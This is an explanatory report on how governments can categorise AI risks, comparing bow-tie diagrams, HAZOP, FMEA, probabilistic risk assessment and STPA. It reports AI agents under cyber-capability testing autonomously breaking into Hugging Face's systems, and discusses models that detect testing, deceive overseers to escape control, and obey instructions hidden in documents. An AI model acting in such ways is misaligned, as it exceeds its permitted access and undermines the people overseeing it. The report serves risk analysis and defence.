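# Structured Risk Taxonomies for Government Deliberation on Advanced AI

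## What a risk taxonomy is and why governments use one

A risk taxonomy is a defined set of categories for sorting the possible harms of a technology. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry all use some form of one. Governments have begun to do the same for advanced AI, meaning the most capable of the general-purpose systems that write text, produce code and carry out tasks for users. The categories help determine which ministry is responsible for a problem, which duties a statute imposes and which events are counted in official statistics.

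### The basic terms

The word "risk" has no settled definition. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define it. The committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. More than a decade later, Aven (2010) still listed several competing definitions, including expected loss.

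A hazard is a condition or source that could lead to harm. Harm is the damage done to people, property, institutions or rights. A risk is a possible harm, described by what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. Similarly, an AI model that can write malicious software is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can access it and what safeguards are in place.

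A threat is a possible direct cause of the unwanted event, and a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat take effect. For the rowboat, a storm is a threat, a rotten plank is a vulnerability and a drowning is the harm. Computer security specialists often also use "threat" for the attacker, which can cause confusion when they meet with safety engineers.

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into defined categories, usually arranged in levels, according to a stated rule. With a plain list of AI risks, such as voice-cloning fraud, biased hiring software and a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, a reader can't tell where a new risk belongs or whether it is already listed under another name. The feature that separates a taxonomy's categories is its basis of division. If the basis is cause, voice-cloning fraud goes under misuse, which covers harm that people deliberately use an AI system to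 cause. If the basis is consequence, it goes under financial loss.

A risk register is a separate document that lists specific risks, each with ratings and a responsible owner. For example, it might list voice-cloning fraud against pensioners, rate it as likely and moderately severe, and name the finance ministry as its owner. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into identification, which pinpoints hazards, and analysis, which evaluates their likelihood and severity. A taxonomy mainly helps with identification and needs no ratings, while a register records the results of both stages.

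### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet, made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

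Kaplan later gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%. Its consequences are a loss of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and a damaged reputation, so the damage $x$ need not be a single number. Kaplan and Garrick formally define a hazard as the set of scenarios paired with their damage, without the probabilities.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence", which keeps the two separate. When multiplied, a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, yet few governments would treat them alike. Their definition of risk as a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequences is still in use, and appears in the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

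In their 1981 paper, Kaplan and Garrick point out that each scenario $s_i$ is really a category of scenarios. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They add that the categories should be mutually exclusive, so that the same event does not appear in two of them. Anyone who fills in the triplets has therefore drawn up a taxonomy first, and the probabilities depend on how it divides up the scenarios.

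Their paper also addresses a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known American analysis of nuclear accidents. The critic argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in what the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick concede this and add one more category, $s_{N+1}$, for "other". Analysts can then estimate the probability of this category. They always have one piece of evidence, which is that no such scenario has occurred yet, since any that had would already be on the list. That evidence carries some weight for a fleet of similar reactors with a long operating record, but much less for AI systems that developers replace every few months.

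### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers often draw the path from cause to harm as a bow-tie. Lines from the causes on the left meet at a single event, the knot, and lines to the consequences fan out to the right. Barriers on the left-hand lines prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage. Hamburg University of Technology's *Bow-tie analysis* (2019) tentatively traces the first diagrams to an Imperial Chemical Industries course in Australia in 1979. Royal Dutch Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988.

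Aviation regulators call the knot of a bow tie diagram the "top event". The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Creating BowTies* defines it as undesirable but recoverable, which puts it before the accident. In an example from the Military Aviation Authority's *Bow tie methodology description of examples*, the hazard is two or more aircraft flying near each other in one class of British airspace, and the top event is the loss of safe separation between two of them, which may or may not lead to a collision. A threat on the left might be a pilot who has not seen the other aircraft, and a barrier on the right might be an on-board collision warning. The Australian defence regulator DASA uses "cause" in its *Bow Tie Methodology* where its British counterpart uses "threat".

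*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) presents a bow-tie diagram for AI. Its central event is a human's loss of effective control over a powerful AI agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. The causes, on the left, include capabilities that emerge unexpectedly and a system that only appears to share its developers' aims. The barriers on that side are testing for anomalous behaviour and limits on computing power. On the right, the agent pursues its own goals and acquires resources, and the worst outcome is global catastrophe. The barriers there include internationally coordinated shutdown and a prepared incident response.

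A bow-tie diagram shows how the same risks can be sorted by cause, event or consequence. If three causes can lead to one event, and that event can have four consequences, the diagram contains twelve paths from cause to harm. A taxonomy by cause groups these paths under three headings, a taxonomy by consequence under four, and a taxonomy by event under one. All three are valid, but an official who reads only the headings will get a different picture of the risks from each.

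*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that developers could borrow from other industries, warns that the bow-tie technique tends to over-simplify and often makes existing knowledge explicit without producing any new knowledge. Making existing knowledge explicit may be enough for a deliberating committee. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Where did bowtie come from* says that diagrams the regulator built with industry experts helped promote a shared understanding of aviation risks.

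### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack. It reported the attack to the local police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems, and no human had directed the individual steps. Booth judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

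By then, the UN General Assembly had set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts. In September, the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the incident. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. He said all three came together in a real system. The panel's main finding is that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable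 agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one.

It is debatable whether the July events were a loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Hindustan Times conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the label. In remarks included in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that it blurs the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward function, since people had directed the system to do the task and given it the access it needed. The panel's definition does not quite settle the question, because people did eventually stop the agents and the answer depends on what "reliably" means.

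Choosing the knot, the event at the centre of the diagram, raises a similar difficulty, because two different diagrams of this incident would both be accurate. If the knot is the agents' departure from the test environment, the incident is a failure of control, and the intrusion at Hugging Face is one of its consequences. If the knot is the intrusion, the incident is a cyberattack, and the agents are the threat.

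### What governments use categories for

A government setting an agenda needs a few broad headings that a minister can remember, and a little overlap between them does no harm. The most important choice is which risks to include at all. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (here, harms from AI's wide use across society). It covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and omits the bias, privacy, environmental and copyright questions that the 2025 edition addressed. It is meant to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's, whose preliminary report covers seven domains, according to UN News' *The science is here* (2026). A government that took its agenda from the safety report alone would have no heading for the four omitted subjects.

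Once a subject is on the agenda, someone has to take responsibility for it. Departments are mostly organised by sector or function, such as health, energy, finance and policing, so a heading like "malfunction" concerns all of them, and no single department is clearly responsible for it. The Hugging Face incident went first to the police because it looked like a crime to the victim. A cyber-security agency or any body that oversees AI developers would have an equal claim to it.

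A taxonomy used to compare priorities must meet stricter requirements. Its categories must not overlap, or officials will count the same harm twice. They also need to be about equally broad, because a risk split into ten entries will look smaller in each entry than a risk left whole. If the ranking is to guide spending, the risks within each category should also respond to similar remedies. "Malfunction" meets this last requirement poorly. The UN panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, separates ordinary mistakes, which a more competent system makes less often, from misalignment, which greater competence can make worse. Spending to make systems more capable could therefore reduce ordinary mistakes while worsening misalignment.

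People who draft law need boundaries that a company can apply to itself before anything has gone wrong, so the EU's AI Act attaches duties to kinds of application. Older statutes often attach liability to a person's conduct and intent, and they fit the July incident badly. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the reported actions would probably fall under the main US computer-crime statute if a human had performed them, but no individual operator directed the activity. The firm also sees a possible gap in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of real-world cyber harm should itself be an offence. The headings "misuse" and "malfunction" are adequate for an agenda, but they don't address that question.

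When incidents are counted by cause, the count depends on what a clerk recording them knows at the time. On 16 July the clerk would reasonably have entered the Hugging Face breach as misuse, an attack by unknown people with AI tools. After 21 July the same clerk would have had to move it to malfunction. The harm had not changed, so a count by consequence would have stayed the same. Analysts who study causes may reasonably want several labels for one event, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* files the incident under more than one indicator of loss of control. But adding up the labels would overstate the number of incidents. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, so counts also have to be comparable across countries.

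These demands conflict. Categories broad enough for an agenda make laws vague, and a clerk may not know a cause that matters to an investigator. A common scheme does help departments compare findings, and each extra scheme takes time and risks mistranslation. On balance, though, it seems more workable to share definitions of terms and allow more than one way of dividing risks, recording each event once and labelling it separately by cause, consequence and sector.

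### The evidence dilemma

Governments also have to choose categories before they have conclusive evidence about the risks. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capability quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They also note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

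In reply to the nuclear critic, Kaplan and Garrick argued that an incomplete scenario list cannot by itself count against building reactors, because the list for whatever people do instead is incomplete too. Waiting is also a course of action, with its own scenarios, probabilities and consequences. But the argument does not show that the two lists are equally incomplete, and a new technology may well have more unlisted scenarios than the arrangements it replaces.

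A taxonomy cannot determine when a government should act, but it can reduce the harm from what officials don't know. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls it intractable to enumerate every possible harm from AI systems, and sorts hazards into categories to structure the search. Officials can create a category before anyone can rate the hazards in it. In the 1981 terminology, the UN panel's brief describes a hazard, because it discusses scenarios and consequences but gives no probabilities. An official could use it to open a category for loss of control, record incidents and near misses there, and leave the probability blank until there is an estimate to enter. But a category attracts staff, budgets and rules whether or not the evidence ever arrives, which is the entrenchment that Bengio and colleagues warn about. A provisional category therefore needs a review date.

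## How nuclear, chemical and aviation engineers list what can go wrong

Someone has to find the hazards before officials can sort them into categories. Experts who just brainstorm tend to recall accidents they have seen or read about, so safety engineers use methods in which a team goes through a system piece by piece and asks the same questions about each piece. The chemical industry uses HAZOP, manufacturers use FMEA, and nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. A newer method, STPA, has spread through aviation, carmaking and rail. Each method starts its analysis from a different point, so they tend to find different hazards.

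### HAZOP

*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, describes the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, as a workshop that looks for deviations from design intent, which is what each part of a process should do. A facilitator divides the process into steps, using a description such as the piping diagram of a chemical plant. At each step the team combines a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "other than", with whatever the step should deliver. If a pipe should carry 50 litres of coolant a minute, "no" means no flow, "more" means too much and "other than" means some other liquid. For each deviation the team asks what could cause it and what would follow, and records the answers in a worksheet.

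The same procedure works on a simple AI deployment. Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters, and a caseworker reads each summary before deciding the claim. The design intent of the summarising step is to produce one accurate summary of each letter before the decision is due.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
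| No | No summary appears | The software cannot read handwriting | The claim sits unnoticed |
| More | The summary contains facts that are not in the letter | The model invents a plausible detail | The agency refuses a valid claim |
| Less | The summary leaves out a disability | A long letter mentions it only once | The agency pays too little |
| Reverse | The summary reports a withdrawn claim when the claimant is disputing a decision | The model misreads a double negative | The agency closes the case |
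| Late | The summary arrives after the deadline | The supplier's service is down | A payment stops |
| Other than | The model obeys an instruction hidden in the letter | Someone has written text aimed at the model | The agency pays a fraudulent claim |

A team asked only about "errors in summaries" might well have missed the last row. But the guide word is only a prompt, so someone on the team has to know already that language models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they process.

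The team can also find deviations only in steps it has listed. If nobody lists "the caseworker compares the summary with the letter", no guide word will prompt the team to consider that caseworkers may stop comparing after a few months of good summaries. Because the team takes one deviation at a time, it can miss two small deviations that together do harm. The method also needs a design intent. An engineer can state the intended flow through a coolant pipe in litres per minute, but "accurate summary" is vaguer, and a general-purpose chatbot that people can ask about anything has hardly any design intent to deviate from.

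### FMEA

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from parts. The team lists the components of a system and, for each one, the ways it could fail, the causes and the effects. In the common scored version, the team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means that the failure is very hard to notice in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number:

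$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

In the benefits example, an invented detail in a summary might score 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 224. A missing summary might score 4, 4 and 1, which multiply to 16. Its detection score is low because the caseworker sees the blank screen at once. The team ranks the failures by these products and works on the highest first. The detection score is useful for AI because fluent mistakes are easy to overlook.

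The multiplication is harder to defend. A leaking brake hose with scores of 9, 3 and 4 gets 108, and so does a sticking seat motor with scores of 3, 9 and 4. The scores are also only ranks, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4, and it is unclear what the product measures. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies more strongly here, because they were considering actual probabilities rather than ranks.

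FMEA also examines failures one at a time, and some accidents happen even when every part works as designed. Nuclear engineers developed a more elaborate method for accidents that require several failures in sequence.

### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident and identifies the sequences of events that could lead to one. Its inputs are the plant's design, failure data for its components and a list of initiating events, which are disturbances that require the safety systems to respond. Analysts group these events by the response they require. For example, pipe breaks of similar size go into one group because they require the same pumps.

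Analysts follow each group forward through an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. To estimate how likely each failure is, they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its causes. The output is a set of accident sequences, each with an estimated frequency.

Suppose a plant loses its main cooling supply once every ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 per year. It has two backup pumps, A and B, either of which can cool the plant alone. The fault tree for pump A has three causes: a motor fault (probability 0.006 each time the plant needs the pump), a valve that someone left closed (0.003) and a loss of electric power (0.001). Any one of them stops the pump, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. Because the probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to estimate the pump's failure probability, which is 0.01. For independent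 causes that must occur together, the analyst uses an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities.

Pump B has the same fault tree. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year, so the rate of core-damaging accidents is 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001 a year, which is one every 100,000 years.

Now suppose that both pumps run on the same power supply. A loss of power stops both at once, and only the other causes, which add up to 0.009 for each pump, remain independent:

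$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

| Path through the event tree | Frequency per year, separate power | Frequency per year, shared power |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 0.00099 | 0.00089 |
| Both fail, core damage | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

The accident is now almost eleven times as likely, about one in 9,250 years, although each pump is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third pump on the same supply would improve the estimate only to about one accident in 10,000 years, because the loss of power would stop that pump too. With three separate supplies, the estimate would be one accident in ten million years.

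*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, cites aviation requirements that the probability of catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers cannot fly a new design for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers have to combine the failure probabilities of separate parts. The estimate is only as reliable as their grounds for treating those parts as independent.

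A similar doubt applies to an AI service that screens users' requests with one filter and the model's answers with another. If each filter misses 1% of dangerous exchanges, the developer can claim that only one in 10,000 gets past both if the filters fail independently. But if they learned from the same examples, a request in an unusual language might get past both for the same reason. The developer would need to measure how often the second filter fails when the first has failed.

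### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The first large test of these methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 as WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It listed breaks in the cooling system by size, rupture of the reactor vessel, and "transients", which are disturbances such as a loss of outside power or of the water that feeds the steam generators. The team used event trees to trace the accidents that could follow, then grouped those accidents by how much radioactive material they would release. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

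The Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group supported event and fault trees and thought regulators should use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found the study hard to follow and thought the executive summary described the contents poorly.

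The group also criticised the treatment of common causes. Where the team could not measure how far two failures depended on each other, it took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For the pumps in the example above, the extremes are 0.0001 (fully independent) and 0.01 (fully dependent), so the mean is 0.001. That is close to the right answer for one shared power supply, but only by coincidence, because the formula does not account for power supplies or any other physical cause. In March 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems together. It started when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation.

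The review group accepted that no set of event trees can be complete. It thought analysts should instead aim to show that what they leave out adds little to the risk. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

Two months later, the water supply to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that the system held too much water. The operators therefore cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically and was working, and about half the core melted.

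People have read this accident as both vindicating and refuting the study. The accident was on the study's list in the sense that the study included transients and small leaks, which it rated as more important than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. But its estimates of human error mostly covered tasks left undone, such as a valve that nobody reopened, and included little about operators turning down a working safety system because of misleading instrument readings.

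In 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and the core survived. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for risks that people understand in principle but that an assessment misses. Three Mile Island fits that description better than the usual picture of an unimaginable accident. How complete a list of risks is therefore depends partly on whether the people who keep it hear about near misses.

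### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents in which people and equipment act on wrong information about what is happening. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote its handbook, treat safety as a problem of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the four stages of STPA.

Analysts begin with losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and with the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Next, the analysts draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program. In the third stage, the analysts take each command, or control action, and ask whether it could lead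 to a hazard in any of four ways:

- nobody gives the command when the situation needs it;
- someone gives it when it causes a hazard;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. The output is a list of unsafe control actions and their causes, each linked to a loss.

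Koessler and Schuett illustrate this with the handbook's example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The losses include deaths and damage to the plane, and one hazard is the plane leaving the runway. The flight crew, the automatic brake and the hydraulic controller all act on the wheels. One unsafe control action is the crew not braking by hand when the automatic brake is doing too little. The analyst would also consider braking at the wrong moment, braking too late and releasing the brakes too soon. Trouble could arise if the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, because both controllers would then have false information about the plane's motion. No component has to break for this to happen, so FMEA could easily miss it. At Three Mile Island, the matching entry would be emergency cooling that stops too soon because a light misleads the operators.

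The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is mixed. Koessler and Schuett report its inventors' claim that it has identified more causes than other techniques, but also cite a textbook view that it may find different causes, not additional ones. They add that it takes a long time to learn and apply, and has no standard procedure. Mylius points to a pilot project at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The project suggests that STPA can be done with modest staff time, though the estimate of prevented incidents was made in hindsight and the project covered only service reliability at one company.

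STPA gives no probabilities, so a team can put the worst losses first but cannot use the method to tell which of two routes to the same loss is more likely.

### Attempts to apply the methods to AI

According to Koessler and Schuett, by 2023 researchers had adapted HAZOP to computer vision and FMEA to AI risks more broadly, and others had drawn fault trees for a takeover by a superintelligent system. Their own review, which concentrated on catastrophic risks, began with an international standard on risk assessment and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They chose ten of more than 100 techniques. They left out HAZOP, FMEA, event trees and fault trees, which they regard as hardware-reliability methods that may be too simple for risks with many interacting technical, economic and political causes. They would reconsider if hardware became more critical,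 for example if AI systems became part of critical infrastructure or if one AI system had to keep another in check.

They did select STPA, although the standard does not list it. They also recommend the bow-tie diagram, which is in effect a fault tree joined to an event tree, so they do not reject trees entirely. They advise companies to start with a bow-tie and use STPA to expand on the complicated parts.

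Wisakanto and colleagues take the opposite view of PRA and have adapted it for AI. Their assessors look for hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. They imagine each item under these headings at its highest plausible level, with everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider hazards of competence, where the system succeeds at something harmful, such as helping a fraudster write convincing letters in the benefits example, and hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something useful, such as when it omits a disability.

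The assessors then trace each hazard step by step to a harm and estimate its likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each step allows for its dependence on the one before. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the result is 0.001. Because precise figures would be spurious, assessors use broad bands that descend by orders of magnitude, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 to beyond 1:10¹². They also have to record their evidence and assumptions.

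Errors multiply along the chain, so broad bands do not remove the difficulty. If the second and third estimates could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.1. An official could not set a budget from that range, but could still use the exercise to see which step deserves more testing.

The framework also differs from nuclear practice in how it combines scenarios. A nuclear analyst adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest risk level in each group, so that averaging does not dilute the worst case. However, ten separate routes to a serious harm then get the same score as one, so the overall score is useful as a warning but does not estimate total risk.

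Mylius applies STPA to an AI model inside a company. The findings describe circumstances in which a safeguard would fail, such as a command that comes too late or one that seems to have worked when it has not. Many of them concern people and procedures as much as the model. Mylius concludes that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. According to Mylius, the safety frameworks of leading AI companies in 2025 mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of identifying hazards. STPA's advantage is plausible but has not yet been measured. The analysis worked from a published scenario, and Mylius recommends that companies run a pilot and compare the results with what their current techniques find.

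Rismani and colleagues also build on STPA in their 2024 process-oriented hazard analysis. Mylius cites their case studies as examples of how unsafe control actions can lead to losses in narrow AI systems, which have a limited task. A narrow task gives the analyst something close to a design intent, so success with these systems does not show whether the method works for a general-purpose model.

### Where AI differs from a reactor

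The most obvious obstacle is the lack of failure statistics. The figure of 0.006 for a pump motor could come from years of maintenance records at many plants, but no such record exists for AI systems causing catastrophes. Wisakanto and colleagues answer that PRA has always had to deal with rare events, and that a documented estimate within a factor of ten is better than an unexamined intuition. Mylius answers that qualitative judgement may be the most appropriate method where data are sparse and the stakes are high, because quantitative methods can fail for events without precedent.

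PRA seems better suited to setting priorities, because a government needs at least a rough idea of likelihood to decide whether AI-enabled fraud deserves more money than AI-enabled cyberattacks. STPA seems better suited to rules about safeguards. A government can require a developer to fix a shutdown procedure that would act too late, even if nobody has estimated how likely an accident is.

Adversaries are a harder problem for PRA because they look for ways to make a system fail. Someone who wanted to damage the plant in the example would attack the shared power supply rather than wait for two motor faults, and the figure of 0.001 would then be of little use. Wisakanto and colleagues propose using results from red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose. If testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, assessors can enter that rate as partial evidence for one step in a chain.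 But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent and had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be about 97%. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many opportunities there are for each step, and for deliberate attacks this number may matter more than the success rate.

The AI system may itself be the adversary. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. They warn that such a system might discover and exploit unforeseen failure modes. Koessler and Schuett suggest an STPA in which the loss is a model escaping human control and safeguards fail because the model deceives or manipulates the people running them. STPA can represent this because feedback to a controller can be false for any reason, including deceit. But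 its four questions do not measure how good the model is at deceiving people. Measuring that requires testing the model, and a deceptive model might behave differently in tests.

An AI model may also gain new abilities through further training or new tools, whereas a nuclear plant changes slowly and its owners can update the trees when they replace a pump. Proponents respond that developers can repeat the analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues want developers to name in advance the events that trigger a new assessment, such as a major update or the discovery of a new way to misuse the model, and to make one person responsible for starting it. Mylius argues that repeating the analysis takes less work with an STPA diagram, because it shows which control actions a change affects. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 94% thought that developers should assess risks before training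 a model as well as before releasing it. Before training, though, assessors have to predict what the model will be able to do.

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a blueprint. STPA partly avoids this problem by treating the model as one part of a larger system. An analyst can examine the design of the other parts, such as filters, identity checks and incident response. Koessler and Schuett describe STPA as a method for inherently dangerous systems, and they expect it to help more with controlling AI systems than with aligning their aims with what people intend. That is a considerable limitation, but governments can inspect a company's controls more easily than a model's aims.

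### How complete a list can be

None of these methods can prove that its list is complete. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) call the risk of overlooking something the key challenge in identifying hazards. Their long catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI is meant partly as a checklist, and they expect checklists to make oversights much less likely. But they state that the catalogue is not exhaustive and that lists derived from it should not be treated as exhaustive either. They also note that a safety measure can itself be a source of risk, which is easy to forget when hazards and remedies are listed in separate columns.

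A checklist can narrow a team's attention as well as widen it. Koessler and Schuett observe that checklists tend to miss hazards nobody has thought of, and that open-ended questions help but require more expertise from those who answer them. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made categories and examples may similarly anchor their own assessors, and that no current method fully deals with unknown unknowns.

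Koessler and Schuett give the usual advice to combine methods. For the benefits agency, HAZOP might find the hidden instruction in the letter, FMEA would draw attention to errors that are hard to notice, and STPA would identify who can switch the system off and how they would know that they should. An event tree could then show whether the caseworker's check is independent of the model, which it isn't if the caseworker sees only the summary.

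Combining methods helps less if the same people apply all of them, because they take their blind spots from one workshop to the next. An AI model that helps them may likewise share a blind spot with the model under assessment if the two are closely related, much as the two pumps shared a power supply. Mylius suggests that language models could take over parts of an STPA to reduce the burden on human experts, but also cites a 2025 study in which Graydon and Lehman consider such uses experimental until further research shows that they work.

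A government can at least ask how a list was made. Mylius recommends that AI developers name their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks, so that outsiders can judge the claims based on it. The team behind a national list could similarly record which methods it used, where it drew the system's boundaries and who took part. It should also record the hazards it considered but left out, and why, because a later near miss may show that one of them belongs on the list.

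## How current taxonomies divide the risks of advanced AI

The leading AI taxonomies cover many of the same risks but divide them differently. Some sort risks by their causes, on the left of the bow-tie diagram, others sort them by their consequences, on the right, and several mix the two.

### Source

The second *International AI Safety Report* sorts mainly by source, on the left of the diagram. Bengio and colleagues list eight risks under its three categories:

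| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

The first two categories are malicious use, where a person uses the system to do harm, and malfunction, where the system itself goes wrong. The third category, harm from AI's wide use, can occur without either. If law firms stop hiring junior staff because AI systems draft contracts well, nobody has misused the software and it has not failed. Job losses are also a consequence, so this category belongs on the right side of the bow-tie. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a dangerous fault in one such model could be a systemic risk under EU law and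 a malfunction in the report.

Because the report classifies risks on two different bases, some risks fit in two categories. Bengio and colleagues discuss AI companion apps under human autonomy, since a small share of users show signs of increased loneliness. But if a company designed such an app to exploit lonely people, an official could equally file it under influence and manipulation, a category of malicious use.

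Before 2019, analysts mostly divided AI risks into accident and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structure, for the conditions under which people build and use AI. Their abstract gives the example of nuclear deterrence, which AI might destabilise. Suppose one country's AI systems become good enough to find another country's hidden missiles. In a crisis, the second country may fire its missiles before it loses them, even though every AI system works as intended and nobody has misused one.

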